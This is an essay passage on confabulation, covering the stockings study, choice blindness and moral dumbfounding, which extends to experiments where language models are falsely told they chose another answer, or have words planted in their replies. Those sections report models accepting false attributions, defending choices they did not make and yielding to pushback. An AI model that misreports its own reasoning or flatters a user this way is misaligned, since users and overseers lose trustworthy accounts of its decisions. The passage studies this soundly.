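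Shoppers explained their choices by citing things like the stockings' knit, weave or sheerness. None mentioned position unprompted. When interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad. In a similar survey, 378 people who compared four different nightgowns also favoured those on the right.

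These figures describe a group and are weaker evidence about any one shopper. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The published shares correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, a pattern that position could have produced by changing as few as about 11 of the 52 choices. Nobody can tell whose choices changed, and some of the people who denied a position effect may have been right. The reasons they gave are harder to defend, because no pair was sheerer or better knitted than another.

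A second experiment has the same ambiguity. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never cited the word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. But half of those who gave the expected answer would probably have given it anyway, and a mother's use of Tide could have combined with the word pair to bring it to mind. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may often have been only part of the cause, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more.

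People also credited influences that had no measurable effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and only some of them saw a description of the baby's messy crib. Both groups reported the same emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

These findings don't show how often people are wrong about the causes of their choices in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also say that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

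### The shovel and the siblings

Researchers in the stockings study had to infer the cause of a choice from a pattern across many people, but with a split-brain patient they could control the cause directly. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand and receives visual information from the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech.

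In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, P.S. said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which gave this answer, had not seen the snow. It could see the shovel and the pointing hand, and it produced an explanation that fitted them.

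This is unusually clear evidence that people can give a wrong explanation fluently and sincerely without noticing that they are missing information. It can't show how often people with intact brains do so, because surgery had cut the main route for the relevant information to reach the speaker.

In Jonathan Haidt's studies of moral judgement, an interviewer challenged people's reasons one by one. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. About 80% of the 30 students who heard it thought the siblings had done wrong. Many mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they tended to abandon the reason but keep the verdict. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that a rapid emotional reaction produces the verdict, and that people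 usually reason afterwards to defend it.

Later critics question whether the students lacked reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that nobody would be hurt. Someone who still thinks the siblings ran a serious risk has a reason for condemning them, even if an interviewer has ruled it out. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who appeal to harm in these interviews often don't apply the same principle to other cases, which suggests that the principle did not produce the verdict. The dispute is partly about what the interviews measure, since people may have had a reason for a judgement even if they can't defend it under questioning.

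### What Nisbett and Wilson concluded

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. People often cannot report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgements and choices, so any introspective access they have is not enough to make such reports generally reliable. When people do report these effects, they may be relying on beliefs about what usually causes what rather than on a memory of the process. Their reports are sometimes correct, but only because such a belief happens to fit the case, not because of direct awareness.

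Nisbett and Wilson write that "we will often be right about the causes of our judgments and behavior", which is a much weaker claim than the slogan that people don't know why they do things. If a stranger hits you and walks off, you will know why you dislike him. They expect people to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Order and position don't seem plausible, because nobody thinks of them as reasons to like a nightgown, and the paper lists them among the influences people are especially likely to miss.

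They also grant that each person has private knowledge of what she is attending to, how she feels and what she intends, which covers much of what philosophers call a motive. They doubt that people have the same knowledge of the process that leads from a stimulus to a response. A person could be ignorant of that process and still know what she was trying to do.

### When people can report on their own thinking

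The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a verbal report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People can usually report what they are attending to during a task or just after it. They do badly when asked about something they never attended to or a cause they can only infer. A shopper might have been able to say "this one feels smoother" as she handled the third pair. To know whether position had affected her choice, she would have needed to know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement, and she had seen only one.

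Nisbett and Wilson partly anticipated this. They allow that people might report accurately if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a choice or trained them to watch their own thinking. They claim to have shown only that people's access to their thinking is too poor for them to say accurately, seconds or minutes later, what influenced them.

Some evidence supports Ericsson and Simon's emphasis on timing. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, review experiments in which people weigh several pieces of information and researchers estimate statistically how much each piece counted. In a 1972 study, 13 professional stockbrokers judged shares and then stated how much weight they had given each factor. Their stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights implied by their judgements. In a 2006 study by David Lagnado and colleagues, people learning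 a prediction task rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction, and their ratings closely matched the implied weights.

The form of the question also matters. Family doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 charts, each showing the weights implied by one doctor's decisions, and picked the three most like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, so they evidently knew something about how they had decided.

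Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings study asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers tended to examine the pairs from left to right. If each shopper compared every new pair with the one before and switched when the new pair was no worse, she would end up with the last one, because the pairs were identical. Her rule would concern only quality, and position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar but more general argument that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

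The proposed rule can't fully explain the shoppers' choices, though. If everyone had followed it strictly, everyone would have chosen the right-most pair, but 60% chose another. The rule also doesn't fully explain their answers, because a shopper who switches to a pair that is *no worse* than the last has no basis for praising its superior weave.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article addresses this second problem. It calls the stockings study a virtual invitation to confabulate, because no pair was better than any other and any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case would be like judging colour vision in the dark. People may be good at reporting their reasons when they have them, and guess when they don't. The commentary also objects to drawing conclusions about ordinary moral reasoning from dumbfounding interviews, because these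 use hard or marginal cases.

This is a fair objection to any general verdict on introspection, but the comparison with colour vision is imperfect. People in the dark can usually tell that they aren't seeing colours well, whereas the shoppers gave their explanations readily and, if introspection had found nothing, showed no sign of noticing. The commentary also admits that a fairer test would be difficult, since researchers would need cases in which a person has a reason that the researchers already know.

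### Ignorant of a cause, right about the motive

All these objections concern how well the experiments measured self-knowledge. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, denies that the stockings study concerned the shoppers' motives at all. He argues that the right-most pair's position could have made it *seem* smoother, and that a shopper could have chosen it because it seemed smoother. She would then be wrong that the pair was smoother and unaware that its position made it seem so, but right about why she chose it.

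Sandis describes a Professor Moody, who believes that he marks essays purely on merit. When he is in a bad mood, a reference he would otherwise find imaginative seems pedestrian to him. The mood explains why he sees the essay as he does, and he is wrong about how consistent his standards are. But his reason for the low mark is still that the essay seemed pedestrian, not that he was in a bad mood.

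On this view, researchers who claim to have found the "real reason" for a choice are explaining something other than the person's reason for making it. In one marketing study that Sandis discusses, housewives tried the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes and reported that one was too strong, another left clothes dirty and the third was wonderful. The boxes explain these opinions, but a woman who then bought the detergent in the third box would have bought it because she thought it washed well. Sandis argues that her stated reason would play no part in her choice only if the box would have led her to buy the detergent whatever she thought of it.

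That test supports him up to a point. A shopper who learned that the right-most stockings were badly made would presumably have picked another pair, so quality did guide her choice. But that was already clear, because the interviewer had asked her to pick the pair of best quality. Her answer was more specific, for example that this pair was sheerer. For that to have been her motivating reason, the pair must have seemed sheerer before she chose it. The interviewer asked about her impressions only after she had announced her choice, and she may not have noticed any sheerness until she had to explain it. The study therefore leaves open whether she correctly reported a mistaken impression or made up the impression afterwards.

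Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, finds it more likely that the shoppers made up their explanations. She argues that it seems odd for people to see differences between identical items from the start, although they may have come to see them later. She adds that even a shopper who did act on apparent sheerness gave it too much weight in explaining the choice. Nisbett himself took roughly this position in a 1980 book with Lee Ross. They allowed that the shoppers might have had the motives they claimed, but called the shoppers' causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete".

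So even if Sandis is right, some of what Nisbett and Wilson found still holds. The shoppers left position out of their explanations and also denied that it had any effect, and for some of them that denial was false. Leaving out a cause can also matter a great deal to other people. In another of Sandis's examples, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from a gender bias he is unaware of. Sandis says that Frank knows his reason, and that the law may need to distinguish this from discrimination for reasons of gender. But Maureen wants to know whether she would have got the job as a man, and Frank's sincere account of his motive would give her the wrong answer.

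Sandis also accepts that some explanations are pure confabulation, including the reasons people give for choices an experimenter has secretly swapped and the reasons Haidt's participants offered and then dropped. One participant insisted "there's no way I could change my mind" while struggling to say why. Since the participants kept their verdict after dropping every reason, Sandis infers that the reasons had not been supporting it. He thinks their verdict had a cause but that they had no real reason for it, not even disgust.

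He treats split-brain cases the same way, as behaviour that people don't perform for reasons and that therefore teaches little about ordinary action. This description doesn't fit P.S. well. The experimenters had asked P.S. for a related picture, and a shovel goes with snow, so the choice was sensible and looks as much like something done for a reason as the choice of the chicken does. If P.S. chose the shovel because of the snow, he was mistaken about his own motive when he cited the chicken shed. His case suggests that a system can act on one consideration while the part of it that speaks reports another sincerely.

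### What is wrong with confabulating

People could say "I don't know" when they lack the explanation a questioner wants. Philosophers disagree about why they give a reason instead, and therefore about what kind of failing this is.

Keeling thinks people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know the reasons for their beliefs and preferences and be able to state them. Suppose you say you prefer an expensive yogurt because the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat. Even if this is true, your listener will think something is wrong with your preference and will expect to hear about the flavour. According to Keeling, people want to have met this obligation so much that they mishandle their evidence, which makes confabulation a mild form of self-deception. The shoppers could have noticed that the stockings looked alike and that they didn't remember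 comparing the weave, but they overlooked these clues and settled on a plausible reason.

Keeling's best evidence comes from Timothy Wilson and colleagues, who asked people to write down the reasons for their attitudes and told them that nobody would read the answers. The participants still gave unfounded reasons, so a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of a questioner can't fully explain why people do this. Keeling also claims that people invent motivating reasons more readily for themselves than for others, but concedes that no study has tested this directly.

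Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, argues that a confabulator is mainly trying to defend her attitude, not to describe its origins as most accounts assume. One of her examples is Roger, who sits on a hiring committee and invites no women to interview because of a bias he doesn't know he has. He stands by his decision, and when someone questions him, he defends it by saying that none of the women seemed qualified. This view would also explain the shoppers' reaction to the question about position. They thought that they had chosen rationally, and position can't justify a choice even though it may well cause one.

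Bergamaschi Ganapini traces this behaviour to a capacity for argument whose function is to show other people that we reason well and are reliable sources of information. The private answers in Wilson's study do not refute her, since a capacity that evolved for dealing with an audience could operate without one. On her account, Roger's primary fault is that he defends the decision with a bad argument, which someone could expose by reading the women's applications, without investigating his mind. His statement works as a psychological report only because he offers it as a justification, so his poor self-knowledge is a side effect. But the bad argument can't be the only fault, because even a sound defence, like the minister's defence of the sugar tax, can mislead people about what produced a decision.

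Jefferson describes Lisa Bortolotti's "everyday confabulations" as justifications of behaviour that are normally false and have little or no support in the person's evidence. Bortolotti faults people for making claims without adequate grounds, not for being ignorant of the causes, which they often have no way to discover. Such claims can lead to further poorly grounded beliefs, as when a shopper goes on to believe that the stockings she chose really are better made. Bortolotti also thinks that confabulating can have benefits, such as helping people to see themselves as coherent agents and to discuss their choices with others. In *Confabulating Well*, Murphy-Hollies (2024) likewise defends confabulation as more than a failure to track evidence or a way of deceiving oneself about one's character.

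Bortolotti's standard is the easiest of the three to apply without first determining a person's motive. Even a shopper who guessed "because it was on the right" would have failed it, because she would have had no better grounds for her answer than the shoppers who praised the weave.

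## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

The stockings study could not show which shoppers the position of the stockings had influenced. A later experiment found individual people giving reasons that could not have led to their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

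### Swapped photographs

The experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, a second card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up a picture of the face she had rejected and was asked to explain why she had chosen it. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not switched, which gave the researchers ordinary explanations for comparison.

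Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with a description of the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces. Even counting these later claims, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed at most 27% at the time. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment as a hypothetical, and 84% of the people who had just missed every swap said they would notice one.

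Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations for a face the participant had chosen and explanations for one they had turned down. The explanations were also about equally long, and participants were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. They did question their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

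*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) looked for subtler differences between explanations of choices people had made and choices they had not. It counted pauses, hedges, nouns, adjectives and other features in 391 new explanations and found two differences, both in answers that the experimenter had encouraged people to extend. People defending a face they had really chosen used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). But the researchers made nearly 50 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about two differences of this size, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005.

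### What a swap can establish

Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. In the researchers' illustration, someone who picked a blonde woman might cite dark hair as the reason. Dark hair cannot have led to the choice of a blonde, so the experimenter knows that this person's explanation is false. The stockings study could not show this for any single participant.

The method also partly addresses the complaint that the stockings study invited people to confabulate by offering them identical goods. The two faces differed, so participants could have had real reasons for preferring one, and they sometimes reported them. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say she chose the woman for her smile, a reason that must have come from the original choice. Other explanations, such as "she has a nice face", fit both photographs, so the swap cannot show whether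 the speaker remembered them or made them up.

Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, on which confabulation is the norm even when nobody has swapped anything. The similarity between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices doesn't establish this, because a memory and an invention can sound alike. It does show that a listener cannot rely on confidence, detail or fluency to tell them apart. The swap also gives a participant false evidence about what she chose. With no reason to suspect a trick, she may sensibly infer that something about this face appealed to her. Someone explaining an unswapped choice doesn't start from a false premise and may have a real memory to draw on.

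### Reversed moral opinions

People may not care much which stranger's face they prefer. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, reports a similar result for taste in food. Supermarket shoppers who sampled jams and teas detected no more than a third of the swaps. One might still expect people to keep track of their moral and political opinions.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this on 160 people in a park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general moral principles, while others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck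 to the back and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter had the participant read out two reversed statements, confirmed each position by asking "so you do agree that...?", and then asked for their reasons.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually at once, saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of what they had first said, as judged unanimously by three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. Participants missed fewer reversals of strongly held opinions, but they still missed about 31% when their original rating was at the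 very end of the scale.

Some participants may have noticed the change but been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues think this is unlikely. They had told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge or dispute their opinions. Correcting a survey answer is easy and not very embarrassing, and participants seemed surprised when they learned what had happened.

Even so, an original choice can influence a person who doesn't report a swap. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people were less confident about the altered answers, including those they had not identified as altered. *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their own answers. It suggests that people come to defend altered answers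 by treating a survey response as their own behaviour and inferring the reasons behind it.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied choice blindness in people and language models comparing chatbot answers, a kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

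Wu had language models trace the content of each justification and then checked their classifications by hand. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer, so the 91% figure is not a rate of confabulation. One participant, for example, had chosen one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other as "specific and accurate" for a claim about brightness that only the other contained. Another 34.5% described the answer the participant had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen and the participant raised no objection. A further 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants who had never objected to a swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed and gone along with it.

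Wu then gave fifteen language models 200 pairs each and asked them to choose and explain. The next message attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate. If the model had chosen B, for instance, the message began "Great, so you preferred Response A". Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B, saying that it "at least tries to steer the discussion toward a solution", and dismissed A as repetitive. When falsely told that it had preferred A, the model called A focused and clear and criticised B for a confusing tangent.

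Each model's choice and reasons were still in the transcript, so anyone who read it could have corrected the user. The nine models' low acceptance rates therefore do not show that they remembered their choices as a person might. People in the swap experiments had no such record of their choices. Wu's annotators saw only the substituted answer, without the letter they had chosen or the alternative beside it. The results are therefore no evidence that models know their own choices better than people do.

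To test how much the written reasons helped models reject false attributions, Wu ran another version in which the models gave only the letter of their choice in the first turn. Acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false attribution. Wu concludes that some models detect a false attribution by shallow matching against their earlier text, while others go back to the original answers.

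But the letter was still in the transcript, so even shallow matching could have exposed the error when a model that had answered "B" accepted that it had preferred A. The written reasons evidently made some models more likely to object. That does not show that these models had no access to their choice when the reasons were missing.

The models may instead have been complying with the user, whose message treats the false claim as settled and asks for help supporting it. An assistant trained to be agreeable might write the requested defence whether or not its processing registers the contradiction. The defence could even be a good argument for A, and would be false only about what the model had chosen and why.

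In a separate condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data. This result makes compliance a strong candidate explanation for why models accepted false attributions, but it does not prove it, because a model can change its mind without saying anything false about its earlier choice.

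Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the choice of human annotators, which does not directly measure how firmly a model held that preference.

A model can reread its choice only if the choice is in the current conversation. Suppose the employer starts a new conversation, pastes in both applications and asks why the model picked B yesterday. If the service carries nothing over from the earlier conversation, the model has only the employer's word for what it chose, though it may still be able to make a good case for B.

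### Words placed in a model's mouth

Falsifying the transcript comes closer to the card trick, because a model that rereads it then finds evidence for the false choice. Lindsey did this by planting words in Claude Opus 4.1's earlier responses. The model typically said it had not intended a planted word such as "bread", but tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations.

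A model could recognise a planted word in two ways. It could infer from the sentence what it would probably have said, which an outsider could also try to do. Or it could use activations from before the answer, which carry information about the word it was about to produce. Lindsey inserted the concept without changing the text, so the model must have relied at least partly on those activations.

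Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random combinations of sentence and word. Inserting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than inserting an unrelated one did, so the disturbance alone cannot explain the effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the insertion had overwritten what it was reading.

Lindsey's insertion of the concept reduced disavowals most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and by smaller amounts in many other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, the insertion worked only within a limited range of layers and was most effective slightly past the middle of the network. The success rate of about 20% that Wu cites from Lindsey's work comes from a different experiment, in which a model had to notice and name an inserted concept.

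Lindsey used only one wording of the question, and models do not encounter inserted concepts in normal use. The experiment also tests something narrower than the ability to explain a choice, because a model might detect that "bread" was not the word it had been about to produce without knowing anything about why it had been about to produce another. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" and invented an explanation for it, but then backed away from that explanation as too strange.

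Lindsey suggests that the model compares the planted word with its own earlier predictions. Later work by Asvin G. and Lindsey, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), complicates this account. The paper reports that models trained as assistants largely settle on the topic of an open-ended reply before its first word, and become less certain of what comes next when someone plants a reply on another topic. They can also say when someone else has written part of their reply, but this explicit answer comes from a separate mechanism that operates only when needed, just before the model answers. A model can therefore answer correctly without having kept track of which words were its own.

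Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted opinions instead of single words. They used questions on which a model had shown a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games. When they planted text favouring the other option and asked whether any of the text had come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how they had planted it. It never disowned text they had not altered. Under the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of planted reasoning, so a low rate may partly reflect how the researchers asked.

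Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the planted text as foreign. It did so in 28% of trials in one version, where the researchers inserted a complete false answer and then asked for a final choice. The behaviour resembles that of Wu's annotators who described the answer they had originally chosen without reporting the swap. However, those annotators had made a choice and could remember something about it. The model had never answered the question in that conversation, so it may have returned to its usual preference by considering the question afresh.

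## Explanations drawn from shared beliefs about why people act

People who did not notice what caused their choice can still usually give a sensible explanation when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that anyone who claims people lack access to their own thinking must explain where these answers come from. They proposed that people draw on a shared theory, made up of common beliefs about why people choose as they do. The proposal may also apply to language models, which learn from a vast amount of text in which people explain their own and others' actions.

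### Looking for a plausible cause

Suppose a woman says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, she has probably asked herself why people enjoy parties in general, and liking the other guests is an obvious answer. She then quickly checks her memory to confirm that nobody she strongly dislikes was there, but she doesn't examine how the guests affected her mood. Being able to make that check is her only advantage over an outsider.

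Some shared beliefs about why people act are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light changed. Others come from culture, such as the belief that flowers please whoever receives them. Others come from experience, although people tend to notice only the patterns they expect. When no existing belief applies, people look for a cause that resembles the effect. Insomniacs, for instance, blame stress or anxiety and overlook an overheated room, perhaps because a large problem seems to need a large cause.

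Most of these beliefs may well be true. Nisbett and Wilson think explanations usually go wrong because people apply a sound belief to a case it doesn't fit. Sheerness is a good reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another, but not when the pairs are identical. So an explanation tends to be right when the real cause is one people commonly recognise. Stockbrokers, for example, have some idea of how they weigh the facts about a share, but they learned in training how much each fact should count. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that a broker's description of how a colleague weighs the facts might predict the broker's own judgements as well as her description of how she weighs them herself.

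Accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that someone has observed her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson would credit a chooser with awareness of a cause only if she described its influence more accurately than onlookers given a general description of the situation. This observer test compares a chooser's accuracy about her own choice with that of an outsider who has the same public information. If both rely on shared beliefs about why people act, they should give the same explanations and be equally accurate, whether that accuracy is high or low.

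### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file mentioned each of four details: the applicant's good looks, her excellent academic results, a cup of coffee spilled over the interviewer's desk and a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

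The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows calculated each factor's actual influence by comparing the average ratings of readers who had been told about it with those of readers who had not. Onlookers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

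The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with onlookers' predictions | Readers' reports compared with actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Bellows had expected readers to report accurately what influenced their ratings of intelligence, because everyone knows that academic results should count towards such ratings. Onlookers were equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their predictions and the actual influence. On the other three ratings, readers' reports had little relation to the actual influences, and onlookers' predictions were about as inaccurate.

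*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between choosers and onlookers is confounded as evidence that choosers lack access. The objection has force for intelligence, because choosers could have remembered correctly what influenced them while onlookers guessed correctly. It has less force for the other ratings, where the two groups made similar mistakes, which is a reason to suspect that their answers had a common source. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

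### What the averages hid

Averages can also hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose the applicant's looks made one reader like her much more and had no effect on another, and both readers report this correctly. On average, their reports indicate that looks mattered somewhat. Onlookers might predict the same average without knowing which reader was influenced.

In 1978 Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows's study and concluded that the data contained clear evidence of introspective access. MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983) reports that they compared each reader's ratings with her own reports and found small but significant correlations. Readers who said that a factor had influenced them tended to have above-average ratings for that factor.

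This result counts against the strongest version of the shared-theory account, in which a reader's report contains nothing specific to her. But it doesn't establish that readers observed their own thinking. A reader who remembered giving the applicant a high rating could have inferred that the applicant's good looks had helped. An onlooker who knew the rating could have made the same inference, but Nisbett and Bellows's onlookers didn't know the ratings.

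Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was unfalsifiable, because Nisbett and Wilson counted both correct and incorrect reports in its favour. The observer test partly answers this, since it would count against the theory if choosers were regularly more accurate than onlookers. Yet Nisbett and Wilson allow choosers to be more accurate when they know private facts, such as what they were attending to or that they have always loathed being slapped on the back by strangers. A defender of the theory could attribute almost any advantage to facts like these. In the late 1980s the psychologist Peter White, as quoted by Johansson and colleagues, called the original proposal "at present untestable", partly because nobody had managed to separate the process of thinking from its contents.

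Another complaint was that each reader saw only one version of the file, so they could not see what difference the coffee made. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that everyday life is like this too. Showing people many versions creates a different problem, because they can work out what influences them by watching their own ratings, much as an outsider could. Studies that used many versions had mixed results. MacCoun describes one in which teenagers and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges and knew their own priorities better than their relatives did. White found that people who explained each judgement immediately were more accurate about some factors than people who waited a week, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence that memory of the process had helped.

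Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, made people's reports much more accurate without changing what they said. They gave 96 students a similar file, varying only the academic record, the coffee and the accident, and asked half to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise details. The correlation between reported and actual influence was 0.25 for the students who formed an impression and 0.97 for those who memorised details.

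The two groups' reports were very similar (a correlation of 0.85), so the groups differed mainly in their judgements. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the students who memorised details formed few opinions as they read. When they later had to rate the applicant, they applied shared beliefs about what such facts show about a person, so those beliefs described their ratings well. The reports of the students who formed an impression matched the other group's ratings (0.85) far better than their own. People can therefore explain a choice accurately by relying on shared beliefs, provided they also relied on those beliefs to choose.

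### What a language model learns about reasons

A language model learns much of people's shared beliefs about why they act from its training. In the first stage, it learns to predict the next word in text that people have written. After "we invited her to interview because", the writer is likely to mention an achievement and very unlikely to mention where her application was in the pile. A model that predicts this text well has learned which reasons people give for which choices.

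Developers then train the model further on answers that people approve. A person comparing two answers can confirm from A's application that A has led teams, but can't see what happened in the network when the model picked A. Training on approval can therefore reinforce a fitting reason whether or not it influenced the choice. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes this result using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and likely ones. On this view, training favours lovely explanations. In one of the paper's experiments, models tuning software often made changes that worked but misidentified why. Those explanations were about the software, so they are only indirect evidence of how models explain their own choices.

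A model can also do something like the partygoer's check for enemies. Before it answers that A has led teams, it can check the application, which is still in the transcript. Its answer would then be relevant and true of A, but the model would have used no information about how it chose.

The shared theory, however, consists of beliefs about people. Nisbett and Wilson point out that a 40-year-old who expects a loud band to spoil a party for him may have to set his own tastes aside to predict how an 18-year-old will react. Common beliefs about human choices will describe a model's choices well, as they did for the students who memorised the file, where training has led it to choose on the grounds people cite, but badly where it has learned some other way of reaching an answer.

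### Outputs like any other

Sarkar thinks that language models' self-explanations shouldn't be called explanations. He describes them as "outputs like any other", which have the form of justifications but no special connection to the process that generated the answer. He thinks even "rationalisation" suggests too much reflection, so he calls them "exoplanations", because they are exogenous to the output they purport to explain. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

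Sarkar worries that people will give these statements an authority they lack. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. Sarkar wants systems to warn users that AI cannot explain its own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against the answer so that users can judge it themselves.

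Sarkar is right that a model's explanation is an output like any other. But ordinary outputs can depend heavily on internal processing that never appears in words, so this does not rule out that an explanation does too. His argument also needs the premise that the model cannot access information about how it reached its answer, and the stored keys and values put that premise in doubt.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of Claude 3.5 Haiku using stored information to write verse. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit"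 there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Making the change at other positions did not have this effect.

The model's later words therefore depended on a plan it had formed but not written down. This only partly supports the reply to Sarkar, because the model was carrying out its plan, not reporting it. A model asked for a reason may still give the one people usually give, without using the stored information.

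### How Claude added 36 and 59

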